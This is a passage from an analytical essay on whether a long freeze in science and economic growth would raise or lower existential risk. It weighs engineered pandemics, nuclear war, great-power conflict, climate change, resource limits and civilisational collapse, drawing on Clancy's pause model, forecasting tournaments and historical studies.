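The frozen world would also miss out on defences that nobody has invented yet. Clancy gives several reasons to expect science to respond strongly to a new threat. The American institute that funds research on infectious disease received large budget increases after AIDS appeared, and again in the 2000s when the government feared bioterrorism. During Covid, researchers started more clinical trials than the likely death toll would have predicted, and about 5% of new papers after May 2020 were about the disease. In an emergency, a frozen world could spend extra money only on methods it already had.

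Defences against pandemics are better than they were a decade ago. Manufacturers can make vaccines quickly once scientists have identified the target, laboratories can look for new diseases in wastewater, and filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove or kill germs in indoor air. Most buildings lack such lamps, so even under a freeze the world could improve its defences for decades by installing existing equipment. Designing a vaccine against a new virus might count as new technology, though, and a freeze that forbade it would be far more dangerous than one that allowed it.

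Defences that look good on paper may also fail in practice. According to Clancy's summary, a 2022 study by Omberg and Tabarrok found almost no relationship between countries' scores on a 2019 index of pandemic preparedness and how they fared during Covid. If wealthy, well-prepared countries did little better than others, the frozen world might lose less protection than the number of missing inventions suggests.

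### A one-year pause in science

Clancy's model is the most detailed attempt to compare these dangers with the benefits of research. He imagines that the world stops doing science for one year and then resumes. Science takes about 20 years to produce usable technology, which takes another 54 to spread, so the pause has little effect on ordinary life for 74 years. After that, average income is about 0.25% lower than it would have been, and health is about seven months behind.

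In return, the pause delays what Clancy calls the "time of perils" by a year. He uses the term only for biology, to mean a period in which small groups can make viruses much deadlier than natural ones, and he assumes it will begin around 2037 or 2038. The danger then lasts until something, such as advanced AI or a global disaster, transforms civilisation so much that past trends no longer apply. He puts the chance of such a change at 2% a year. A delay is useful because the change might come first, and humanity would then avoid the time of perils entirely.

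Clancy estimates the size of the danger from forecasts made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters (people with good records on short-term predictions) debated with specialists. Only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity. The participants didn't forecast a time of perils directly, so he worked out which annual risks would fit their answers. The table gives these risks and the results from his more realistic model of health.

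| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk of dying in an engineered pandemic, before the time of perils | 0.002% | 0.0075% |
| The same risk during the time of perils | 0.0041% | 0.046% |
| Annual risk of human extinction during the time of perils | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of a dollar spent on science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is better | 19,000 years | 95 years |

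The fourth row compares spending a dollar on science with giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year. With no time of perils, the dollar spent on science would do 69 times as much good. On the superforecasters' figures, the extra deaths barely change this. The experts' figures imply as many extra deaths as a repeat of 2021, the worst year of Covid, about every two and a half years. Even that would remove less than a third of the value of science. The pause would be worthwhile only if the time of perils raised everyone's annual risk of death by more than 0.13%, over three times what the experts expect.

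The exact starting date of the time of perils hardly matters. In Clancy's simpler model, moving it from 15 years away to next year lowers the value of science by only about 5%, using the experts' figures.

### How extinction changes the verdict

The result can reverse once extinction is possible. Clancy measures the future that would be lost in years of wellbeing for the world's present population. Working backwards from his results, a year of science brings benefits worth about 0.030 of such a year on the superforecasters' figures and 0.022 on the experts', or roughly 11 days and 8 days. The break-even point is then approximately

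value of the future = net benefit of a year of science ÷ extinction risk avoided by the pause

That is about 95 years using the experts' estimates (0.022 ÷ 0.00023) and about 19,000 years using the superforecasters' (0.030 ÷ 0.0000016). Anyone who trusts the experts and thinks that humanity has more than a century of decent life ahead should prefer the pause. Trusting the superforecasters instead raises that threshold to about 19,000 years.

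Clancy gives the example of the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects about ten billion people to live on Earth for centuries but not for 50,000 years. On that view, the experts' forecasts would justify a pause, but the superforecasters' forecasts probably would not. If future people were ten times richer, each of their years would count as about 2.2 present years in Clancy's formula, which would reduce the 19,000-year threshold to under 9,000.

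One commenter on his forum post thought that even the higher thresholds were easy to pass, because if humans settled space and their population became a thousand times larger, 19 years of that future would be enough. Another replied that this assumes the value of humanity rises in proportion to the number of people, which many philosophers don't accept. Better biology would probably not settle the dispute, because both sides could agree on every forecast and still disagree about how much a larger population matters.

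Faster science might also shorten the time of perils by producing better defences. In Clancy's model, this period lasts about 50 years on average, so starting it a year early lengthens it by about 2%. To offset this, science would have to reduce the annual extinction risk by about 2%. He estimates that a typical year of science reduces ordinary health risks by only 0.26%. A strong response to an emergency could reduce risk by much more, as the response to Covid did, but the first emergency might kill everyone.

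Clancy thinks there is only about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He gets this by multiplying a 25% chance that the experts are right, a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have yet to be made, and a 50% chance that science won't bring safety sooner. He recommends speeding up science and reducing its dangers as two separate projects.

A 6% chance is small, but the possible loss is very large, as he acknowledges. If the pause has a 6% chance of avoiding the experts' extinction risk, and the cases where science makes people safer are left out, the pause breaks even if the future is worth about 2,000 years of present wellbeing. Many people would value the future more highly than that.

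The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, commissioned three evaluations of the paper, which appeared in late 2024 with a response from Clancy. Reinstein (2025), in *Exceptional Research from The Unjournal*, reports that it was rated as deserving a journal ranked 4.5 out of 5 but likely to end up in one ranked 2. This was the widest gap among the 45 papers he compared, although both ratings came from a single evaluator. Good marks for method don't make the forecasts more certain, and the results are sensitive to modelling choices. Clancy's preferred value for a dollar of science was 220 in the version he first summarised on the forum and about 60 in the May 2024 version, and the experts' threshold for the value of the future was 400 years in the first and about 100 in the second.

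### How much a freeze in 2026 would remove

Rice's freeze would last much longer than Clancy's pause and would stop more. Clancy's pause applies to science, and he assumes that AI companies would keep working. He thinks biologists may have already published everything a terrorist would need, and that better AI may eventually make it usable. If so, a pause in science would come too late to reduce the risk, but a general freeze could still help by stopping AI too.

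If the freeze began in 2026 and the time of perils never arrived, the annual risk of dying in an engineered pandemic would stay at its present level, about half what the superforecasters expect later and about a sixth of what the biosecurity experts expect. The extinction risk would disappear, but only because Clancy assumes that nobody can make an extinction-level virus before the time of perils begins. He chose this assumption because it favours a pause.

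A permanent freeze would avoid a total extinction risk of a little under 1% according to the experts' figures and less than 0.01% according to the superforecasters'. Both sets of figures imply that a freeze would remove the whole risk, but the absolute benefit is more than 100 times larger on the experts' figures.

The assumption is probably too generous to a freeze. Clancy gives a 50% chance that the experts' time of perils needs no further discoveries in basic biology. If a freeze removed all the danger when new discoveries are needed and none when they aren't, it would remove half on average. It would probably remove more, since it would also stop new AI models and laboratory tools, though existing ones would continue to spread. If it removed half the danger when no discoveries are needed, the average would be three-quarters. That seems a reasonable but very uncertain guess for the next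 few decades.

The freeze looks less good over several centuries, because the growing world might eventually become safer. After removing the effects of advanced AI and other extinction risks, Clancy calculates these annual chances of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity:

| | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.18% | 0.41% | 0.13% |

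Suppose risk in the frozen world stays at its 2023–2030 level forever, and risk in the growing world stays at its late-century level after 2100. On the experts' figures, growth adds about 4.6 percentage points of risk between 2030 and 2050, but after that the growing world's risk is 0.05 points a year lower than the frozen world's. Total risk in the two worlds becomes equal around 2140. On the superforecasters' figures, it never becomes equal, because risk in the growing world never falls back to its present level. Clancy warns that the forecasts are too noisy to put much weight on these changes, and most of these pandemics would not be existential catastrophes.

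The risk in a frozen world is also unlikely to stay constant. If the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen doubled every 20 years and defences did not improve, the risk would be 32 times higher after a century. But if governments controlled access to the equipment and cleaned the air in public buildings, the risk might fall well below today's level.

This uncertainty accounts for nearly all of the gap between Rice's figures of 0.3% and 4%. Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next hundred years, while his estimates for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage add up to about 0.3%. The total remaining risk would be roughly 0.3% if a freeze removed all of the pandemic risk, about 1.1% if it removed three-quarters, and nearly 4% if it removed none. Rice could not calculate the share that a freeze would remove because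 Ord gave a single number for all engineered pandemics, without separating those that need new discoveries from those that existing knowledge makes possible.

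## Nuclear war and great-power conflict without growth

Nuclear war is the clearest example of a state risk. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* points out that if all invention stopped tomorrow, the weapons would still exist, and the cumulative risk would keep growing for as long as they did.

A freeze could still change the annual chance of war, because growth affects how powerful countries are and how they treat each other. Even a very large nuclear war might also leave enough survivors to rebuild. So there are two things to estimate:

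annual existential risk = annual chance of a large nuclear war × chance that it ends in extinction or unrecoverable collapse

### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026 (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). About 9,745 of them were available for military use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). Russia and the United States own 83% of these available warheads and nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high-alert missiles.

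The world total of nuclear warheads fell in most years after the cold war, because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than anyone deployed new ones. SIPRI expects the total to start rising. Arms control has also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at their review conference, for the third time in a row.

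Stagnation would do little at first to stop the nuclear build-up. Russia can put more warheads on each of its missiles, and the United States can load more onto its existing launchers and bring empty ones back into use. China has around 620 warheads, is adding them faster than any other country, and has loaded hundreds of missiles into new silo fields. North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. None of this requires a new discovery, and a country without nuclear weapons could build its first with physics from the 1940s. If fear of rivals drives military spending, as Shulman argued, arsenals might keep growing under stagnation until countries could no longer afford to expand them.

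The money might run out fairly soon, though. SIPRI expects the American modernisation programme to finish late and cost much more than planned. Sanctions and the war in Ukraine seem to have slowed Russia's programme, and its new Sarmat missile failed another test in 2025.

### The chance of a nuclear war

No two countries have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace turns this record into an estimated annual chance of nuclear war of 1 in 79, or about 1.3%. But the record is weak evidence, because it is compatible with an annual chance of either 1% or 0.1%. Humanity would have had a 46% chance of avoiding nuclear war for 77 years in the first case and a 93% chance in the second.

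Near misses give some evidence about the risk of nuclear war. In 1980, a faulty computer chip made American warning systems report a nonexistent Soviet attack. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Turning such events into a probability requires guessing how close each one came to war. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the engineer Martin Hellman counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, and gave each a one-in-three chance of doing so. He then guessed that such a crisis had a 10–50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this had a 10–50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a 0.02–0.5% chance of full-scale nuclear war each year, and the range comes entirely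 from his last two guesses.

Wars between nuclear powers can stop short of all-out nuclear war. Acton (2025) distinguishes the escalation of a conventional war into a nuclear one from the escalation of a limited nuclear war into an all-out one. Growth or stagnation could make conventional wars more common without much changing the likelihood of either escalation.

The third method is to ask people. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Spread evenly over 21 years, these estimates are about 0.24% and 0.05% a year, both within Hellman's range.

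At the experts' rate, Rice's thousand-year freeze would contain two or three such wars on average, with only a 9% chance of none. At the superforecasters' rate, the chance of none would be 62%. These forecasts are for the real world, where weapons keep improving and power keeps shifting between countries, so the rate in a frozen world could be higher or lower.

### Whether such a war would be an existential catastrophe

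Blast, fire and fallout could kill hundreds of millions of people but would leave much of the world untouched. A nuclear war could threaten everyone mainly through nuclear winter. Some of the soot from burning cities would rise above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out, and would dim the sun for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. In a 2022 modelling study in *Nature Food*, Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere could kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger.

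Researchers disagree about how much soot would get that high. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Scientists who had predicted severe cooling replied that the area the team simulated contained too little to burn. Nobody can test this with an experiment. The amount also depends on the targets, since warheads aimed at missile silos in open country would start fewer large fires than warheads aimed at cities.

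Even five billion deaths would leave two or three billion people alive, and Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food. Some places, such as Australia and New Zealand, could probably still feed themselves. For the war to be an existential catastrophe, the survivors would have to die out later or never rebuild, and historians and climate modellers have very little evidence about how likely either outcome is.

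The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about nuclear risk in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Clancy also used for pandemics. The superforecasters' median estimates were a 4% chance that nuclear war would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.074% chance that it would cause extinction. The experts' were 8% and 0.55%. Dividing each group's second estimate by its first suggests that a war on that scale would have about a 2% chance of causing extinction according to the superforecasters, and about 7% according to the experts. This is rough, because a ratio of two medians need not match what any single forecaster believed. A war that killed only 10 million people would be much less likely to cause extinction.

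The table gives the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe during a thousand years of stagnation. It combines the annual rates from Williams and colleagues' survey with three guesses about severity.

| Chance that a war killing at least 10 million people becomes an existential catastrophe | Superforecasters' rate of war | Experts' rate of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
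| 1% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 22% |

The two groups' estimates of the chance of war differ by a factor of five, but plausible estimates of its severity differ by a factor of a hundred. Learning more about soot and how societies recover would therefore narrow the overall estimate more than learning more about diplomacy.

The tournament figures also bear on Trammell's guess that most of the present danger comes from things that already exist. He used a total risk of 1% per century as an example. The experts' forecast for extinction from nuclear war comes to about 0.7% per century, which would be most of that total. The superforecasters' forecast comes to less than 0.1%. Ord's estimate for nuclear war was also about 0.1% over a century, though he included unrecoverable collapse.

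### Weapons that nobody would invent

Nuclear powers deter each other because each could retaliate after being attacked. A new technology is destabilising if it threatens this ability, for example by making submarines easy to find. A country that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to fire them early. Missile defence can have the same effect, because defences too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike. The United States plans a missile defence system, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion.

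A freeze would prevent most such weapons, which is probably the best reason to expect it to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Submarines that are hard to find today would stay hard to find. The benefit would be smaller if the freeze began just after someone invented a good way to track them, since one side might then have a lasting advantage.

The false alarms of 1980 and 1983 suggest that a freeze would reduce one source of false alarms but not another. The Soviet satellites behind the 1983 alarm had only recently entered service, and a world without new systems would have fewer such undiscovered faults. The American alarm of 1980 came from the failure of an ordinary part, and parts would keep failing, though a country with a flat economy could afford to replace them. If output fell for decades, a government might keep its missiles ready to fire while its warning radars and satellites wore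 out, which would be more dangerous than either growth or a stable freeze.

### Shifts of power

Many political scientists think wars are most likely when a rising country threatens to overtake a leading one. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen such rivalries over the past five hundred years, twelve of which ended in war. If no country grew, none could rise this way, so stagnation might remove one of the main causes of great wars.

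That evidence is weaker than it looks. The list leaves out cases in which neither great power was rising, so it can't show how often those led to war. Both rivalries on the list that began after 1945, including the cold war, are among the four that ended without war, possibly because of nuclear weapons.

The balance of power would also keep shifting in a stagnant world. If output per person stayed the same everywhere, the size of each economy would follow its population. A country whose population shrank by 0.5% a year would lose about 39% of its output in a century, while a rival with a stable population would lose none. The shifts could be much larger if the technological frontier stood still but poorer countries kept adopting existing technology. India has more than four times as many people as the United States, so if Indians became as productive as Americans are now, India would have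 more than four times America's output.

The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks the age of rising powers is already ending. In an interview with the university news site Tufts Now (2026), he cited ageing populations, heavy debts and a world economy that leaves newcomers little room. He saw some hope in this, because countries can no longer count on the fast population and economic growth that let Germany and the Soviet Union each suffer terrible losses and return as a great power within a generation. He also mentioned research suggesting that older societies with strained budgets are less willing to support wars abroad. But he thought the trend could also lead to war, because declining powers sometimes attack while they still can.

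### Economic growth and wars between states

Statistical studies mostly suggest that growth makes war more likely. Boehmer (2010), in *Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict*, used a worldwide sample of states from 1875 to 1999. He theorized that several years of growth make leaders more determined, so when a dispute turns military, they retaliate and escalate instead of backing down. He found that growth raised the risk of violent conflict with other states, although growth in military spending did not. He did not find that slowdowns led to violence.

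Boehmer and Sacko (2023) found a similar result about war in *Economic Growth's Catalyzing Effect on War*, both for individual countries and for pairs of countries. They think long booms make the public and the elite too optimistic about using force. They also found that trade and democracy made war less likely.

On this evidence, a freeze should reduce the number of wars, but both studies compare states that grew at different speeds in a world that was growing overall. A leader whose country has boomed for ten years may be confident partly because its neighbours have not, and a worldwide halt would remove that difference. It might also make leaders less patient, because those who expect to be stronger in ten years have a reason to wait. The samples contain no long period in which every economy stood still. The closest was the Great Depression, when output fell steeply and then recovered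 at different speeds in different countries. That decade ended in a world war, but a single episode can't show whether a freeze would make war more or less likely.

Most of the violence in such data is also far less serious than a nuclear war, and more than half of the period Boehmer studied came before 1945. Disputes may be more or less likely to escalate when both sides could destroy each other.

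A country's level of wealth may matter as much as its speed of growth. Boehmer and Sobek (2005) argue in *Violent Adolescence* that very poor and very rich states are both less prone to military conflict than states in between. Very poor states can't do much fighting abroad, and very rich ones have less to gain from it. If that is right, growth takes a country into a dangerous stage and then out of it, much as the existential risk Kuznets curve describes for the whole world. A freeze in 2026 would keep India and Pakistan in this middle range. The two countries fought briefly in May 2025, and India attacked air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, though SIPRI reports that both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

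### Trade and zero-sum thinking

Economic stagnation would not necessarily make countries hostile to one another. When total output is fixed, one country can get more only if another gets less, but countries can still benefit from trade because each would be poorer without it. Two nuclear powers that went to war over a fixed amount of wealth would also probably destroy most of it.

Trade itself seems to help keep the peace. *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace* (Mousseau, Hegre and Oneal, 2003) found that economically important trade made deadly military disputes substantially less likely between 1885 and 1992. A full freeze could leave this trade in place, in which case each side would lose as much trade in a war as it would today. But governments would no longer expect larger gains later, so they would have somewhat less to lose. Stagnation that began with a collapse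 in trade would be much more dangerous.

People might still come to see the world as more competitive than it is. Zero-sum thinking is the belief that one person or group gains only at the expense of another. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) start from the anthropologist George Foster's idea that in small farming societies, where land and livestock are limited, one family's gain often really is another's loss. They expect zero-sum beliefs to spread during economic stagnation as well, and to persist after conditions change.

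They tested part of this with the World Values Survey, which asked people in 72 countries how far they agreed that some get rich only at others' expense. Among 91,029 respondents, each extra percentage point of annual growth in their country during their first twenty years went with a zero-sum score about 0.004 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, after controlling for country and year of birth. Somebody who grew up with no growth instead of 2% a year would therefore score about 0.007 higher, a statistically significant but tiny difference.

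Controlling for year of birth also limits what the result can show about a worldwide halt in growth. In effect, Chinoy and colleagues compare people born at the same time in countries that did unusually well or badly. If growth stopped everywhere at once, everyone born in the same year would share the experience, and the method would remove its effect. People might become much more zero-sum in their thinking than the estimate suggests, or they might hardly change because no neighbouring country was pulling ahead.

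In their larger survey, of 20,400 American residents, people whose families had moved up the income ladder were less zero-sum, by about 0.02 for each step up from their parents' position on a five-step scale. Moving down had no significant effect. Each family's position is relative to other families, so people could still move up in an economy that wasn't growing, although others would have to move down. If only moving up affects people's outlook, a stagnant society with plenty of mobility might not become more zero-sum at all.

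The survey did not measure support for war. Zero-sum thinkers wanted more redistribution and tighter immigration rules, which is very different from wanting to attack a nuclear power. Some evidence links stagnation to hostile beliefs, but the step from those beliefs to a nuclear war is mostly a guess.

### Powers whose rise has slowed

Beckley's historical research is more worrying than Boehmer's. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), he argues that the most dangerous countries of the past 150 years have been those whose fast growth was ending. The boom gave them strong armies and high expectations. The slowdown then made their leaders fear that they would miss their chance and that rivals and their own citizens would turn on them.

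An earlier paper by Beckley, *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, examines great powers that had grown by at least 3.5% a year for a decade or more, and whose average growth then fell by at least half over the next decade. He found nearly a dozen, and none quietly accepted slower growth. The United States in the late nineteenth century raised tariffs, built a large navy and took the Philippines. Russia occupied parts of Manchuria and Korea. Japan and Germany went to war in the 1930s and 1940s. After 2009, Russia put pressure on its neighbours and then annexed Crimea.

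Japan's boom also ended in the 1970s, but foreign markets were open and people wanted its products, so it expanded mainly through trade and investment (Beckley 2023, *The Dangers of Peak China*). All five state-dominated economies that slowed while foreign markets were closing turned to military force. The others used a mixture of methods.

The finding that every peaking power expanded is less alarming than it sounds, because Beckley counts buying foreign companies as expansion, as well as invading a neighbour. He also has no comparison group. Fast-growing great powers invaded other countries too, and without knowing how often, we can't tell how much of the violence the slowdowns caused. Boehmer's larger sample does include growing states, and in it slowdowns did not increase violence. Both findings could be right if slowdowns are harmless in most countries but dangerous in great powers that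 recently boomed, which are also the countries most likely to have large nuclear arsenals.

At least three of Beckley's cases had nuclear weapons when their growth slowed: France in the 1970s, the Soviet Union, and Russia after 2009. China would be a fourth. All of them became more assertive abroad in some way, and none has used a nuclear weapon. That is mildly reassuring, but three or four cases are too few to rule out even a 20% chance that such a slowdown ends in nuclear war.

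Beckley's slowdowns also differ from a freeze. A country whose growth fell from 4% to 2% would meet his rule, although its people would still be getting richer. More importantly, its leaders would have reason to fear that other countries would overtake it. In a lasting worldwide freeze, no country would be pulling ahead, so leaders' fear of running out of time to act should fade once people believed the freeze was permanent.

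The danger would be greatest when growth first stopped. India has grown much faster than 3.5% a year for decades, so a sudden stop would make it a peaking power at once, and China, which is already slowing, would stop growing too. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and they dispute their shared border. Their leaders would probably not know whether growth had ended for good, and each might suspect that the other was about to recover first.

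Suppose that made nuclear war twice as likely for twenty years, and the lack of new weapons and rising powers then made it 25% less likely each year than it would have been with growth. The total chance of nuclear war would be the same in the frozen and growing worlds after a hundred years, and lower in the frozen world only after that.

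## Climate change, resource limits, collapse and natural hazards

A nuclear war could break out in any year of a long stagnation, while other dangers would build up slowly as people used up fossil fuels and warmed the climate. In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill compares civilisation to someone partway up a sheer cliff without a rope. A climber who stays still will eventually tire and fall, so the only way to be safe is to reach the top.

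The comparison works if the present level of technology is dangerous, the danger lasts for as long as people stay at that level, and a more advanced level would be safer. In 2022, MacAskill put the chance of stagnation this century at 35%, which made it the most likely of the four paths he considered. That estimate looks too high after four more years of fast progress in AI.

He also thought stagnation could last a very long time. If it had a 90% chance of lasting 200 years and a 10% chance of lasting 10,000, its expected length would be 1,180 years. The unlikely 10,000-year case accounts for 1,000 of those years. A single country could end the stagnation by starting to grow again.

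MacAskill also worries that people might stop at a level of technology they can't sustain. A world stuck with the technology of the 1920s would have had no good substitute for coal and oil. It would have kept heating the planet until the fuel ran out, and then had to manage without it. This is a strong argument against stopping in the 1920s but a weaker one against stopping in 2026, because people already have cheap solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and nuclear reactors.

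### Emissions in an economy that has stopped growing

Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so the planet would keep getting hotter even if the economy and emissions stayed flat. The end notes to MacAskill's book use an estimate from the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, that each trillion tonnes of carbon adds about 1.65°C, with a likely range of 1 to 2.3°C. They add a quarter for other greenhouse gases, bringing the central figure to about 2.1°C. Fossil fuels now release roughly 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year. At that rate, the world would warm by about 2.1°C per century, on top of the roughly 1.4°C so far.

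A stagnant world could reduce its emissions by building more of the clean technology it already had. But Davis and colleagues (2018), whom MacAskill cites, classed 27% of emissions as hard to eliminate. These include emissions from aircraft, ships, steel, cement and the power stations that back up wind and solar power on calm or cloudy days. The next table is based on the assumption that people could burn about 3 trillion more tonnes of carbon before fossil fuels ran out.

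| What happens from today | Extra warming after 100 years | Extra warming after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, with emissions rising 2% a year | 6.2°C | 6.2°C |
| Freeze, with emissions at today's level | 2.1°C | 6.2°C |
| Freeze, with existing technology replacing all but 27% of emissions at once | 0.6°C | 5.6°C |
| Growth, with emissions falling 2% a year | 0.9°C | 1.0°C |

A freeze does much less climate damage than dirty growth over one century, but almost as much over a thousand years, because it burns the same fuel more slowly. After about 180 years, even the careful frozen world in the third row has done more damage than the clean growing world. To stop the warming for good, it would have to eliminate the last 27% of emissions with technology it already had.

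A stagnant world could make some progress on cutting emissions. France and Sweden almost completely decarbonized their electricity using nuclear reactors of 1970s design, and other countries could copy them. Emissions from steel, cement and long flights would be harder to cut, though people could also choose to build and fly less. The warming estimates for the largest emissions totals are rough, because the IPCC is less confident that warming stays proportional to total emissions beyond the first trillion tonnes of carbon. People have already emitted about 0.7 trillion.

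Climate modellers have studied slow growth, though not a complete stop. Their best-known example is SSP3, one of five standard storylines about the coming century, in which countries become rivals, trade less and invest little in education or clean energy. Incomes grow slowly, the population passes 12 billion, and in the version that the IPCC uses most, the world is about 3.6°C warmer by the end of the century than before industrialisation. When modellers added strong climate policy to SSP3, they could not keep warming to about 2°C in any of the main models. SSP3 therefore shows the danger of the kind of stagnation that Ord had in mind, with anxious governments and tight budgets, but it is a poor guide to Rice's freeze because much of its warming comes from population growth and rivalry.

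Researchers who favour an end to growth have reached more hopeful results. Keyßer and Lenzen found in 2021 that if the world economy produced less, the world could limit warming to 1.5°C while building clean energy more slowly and removing less carbon dioxide from the air. In their scenarios, people deliberately use less energy while continuing to replace fossil fuels. The scenarios in both lines of research project temperatures and output only to 2100, and nobody has used them to estimate how likely humanity is to survive.

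### How hot it would have to get

The central estimate in the end notes implies that 3 trillion tonnes of carbon would cause about 7.6°C of total warming, and the top of the likely range implies about 10°C. *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (Schliesser, 2022) quotes MacAskill on warming of seven to ten degrees. MacAskill expects terrible heat and drought in poor tropical countries but finds it hard to see how this could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. He admits that most research has looked at warming of less than five degrees.

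The main reason to expect survivors is that people live in many different environments. *Extinction of the human species* notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all of them. The major food crops die at somewhere between 40 and 50°C. According to MacAskill's notes, 15°C of warming would push parts of the tropics past those limits for part of the year, but not North America, Europe or China.

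Burning fossil fuels also seems unable to cause a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans boil away. In one model with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the planet came close to this at 3,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Burning all the fossil fuels would raise the concentration to about 1,600. A more plausible risk is that low clouds over the oceans, which reflect sunlight, could break up at high concentrations and cause a further jump in temperature.

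*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites a rough suggestion from 2009 that there was a 1% chance of 20°C of warming, which it says would make the planet largely uninhabitable. That much warming is well above what MacAskill's figures imply even if people burn all the fossil fuels, so it would take a much more sensitive climate than most researchers now expect. Ord estimated the existential risk from climate change at about 0.1% over a hundred years. If the economy and technology stagnated while emissions held steady, the risk per century would probably rise, because each century would be hotter than the last.

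Stagnation would also make a given amount of warming harder to cope with. Yields of the major crops have doubled or tripled over the past sixty years, which gives farmers a large margin against heat and drought. Under stagnation, that margin would stop growing except where poor farmers adopted existing seeds and fertilisers. Most researchers also think weak governments and poor economic growth do more than the climate to cause civil wars, so a stagnant country might handle a drought worse than a growing one.

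### Fuel, metals and fertiliser

Fossil fuels are the only major resource that people destroy by using. The coal nearest the surface matters most, because people can dig it up with simple tools. In 2010, surface coal reserves held about 7,800 exajoules of energy, slightly more than the world got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, between 1800 and 1850, the world used only 44 exajoules of fossil energy. A single American mine, North Antelope Rochelle, holds about 24 exajoules.

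The world now burns around 170 exajoules of coal a year. If all of it came from surface mines, the surface reserves of 2010 would last less than fifty years. They will last longer because much of the coal comes from underground, but a stagnant world that kept burning coal could use up nearly all of them within a few centuries, though a world that switched early to other energy would leave most of them in the ground.

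Metals are less of a problem because people can melt down and reuse them, such as the copper in old cables, although they lose some each time. As the best ores run out, miners have to work poorer ones, which takes more energy. Until now, better equipment has mostly made up for this. In a freeze, equipment would stop improving, and metals would probably become gradually more expensive. That would lower living standards, but it is hard to see how it would kill everyone.

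Phosphate rock deserves more attention because crops need phosphorus and nothing can replace it. The US Geological Survey estimates currently profitable reserves at about 74 billion tonnes, which would last about 300 years at the present mining rate of about 240 million tonnes a year. Total known deposits exceed 300 billion tonnes, enough for more than 1,200 years, but some are too costly to mine with present methods. A ten-year freeze would make no difference. In a thousand-year freeze, people would have to recycle phosphorus from manure and sewage. Existing technology could do this, but it would take a great deal of organisation.

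### Whether a plateau makes collapse more likely

The longer a plateau lasts, the more chances there are for wars, epidemics and bad harvests to coincide, and the more a society uses up resources it might need in a crisis. But people who knew growth had ended could store food, maintain their infrastructure and keep their population sustainable. Old farming societies did not reliably do these things, but they knew much less about disease and the weather than people do now.

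Collapse is an existential catastrophe only if people never recover. Suppose the chance of a worldwide collapse is 1% per century and one collapse in ten is permanent. Over a thousand years, the existential risk is about 1%, or about 5% if half of collapses are permanent. So the chance of recovery matters as much as the chance of collapse, and stagnation could make collapse more likely and recovery less likely.

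Past disasters are one reason to think recovery is likely. By 1955, Hiroshima had regained roughly the population it had before the atomic bomb destroyed it. The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, yet European wages more than doubled over the following century, partly because there was more land per person. Even if a catastrophe killed 99% of people today, about 80 million would remain, roughly as many as lived in 2500 BC. They would also have domesticated crops, scrap metal and books. The countries without a defence alliance with a nuclear power have at least 230,000 libraries between them.

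Those examples are weaker than they first appear. The rest of Japan helped rebuild Hiroshima, but after a global collapse there would be no undamaged country to send help. Rome had about a million people in AD 200 and did not reach that population again until the twentieth century. MacAskill's colleague Matthew van der Merwe also pointed out that a small population after a disaster differs from a small population that is growing normally. By analogy, MacAskill was healthy at 20 kilograms when he was six, but he would die if his weight fell to that now.

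Small groups can also lose knowledge. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people gradually gave up complex tools. Their bone tools had vanished by about 3,500 years ago, and when Captain Cook's men offered them fish in 1777, the idea of eating it disgusted them. Farming also did not lead quickly to industry everywhere. By 1500, people in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years without coming close to industrialising. MacAskill thinks survivors of a collapse would find it easier to industrialise, because they would probably know that industry was possible and have some instructions.

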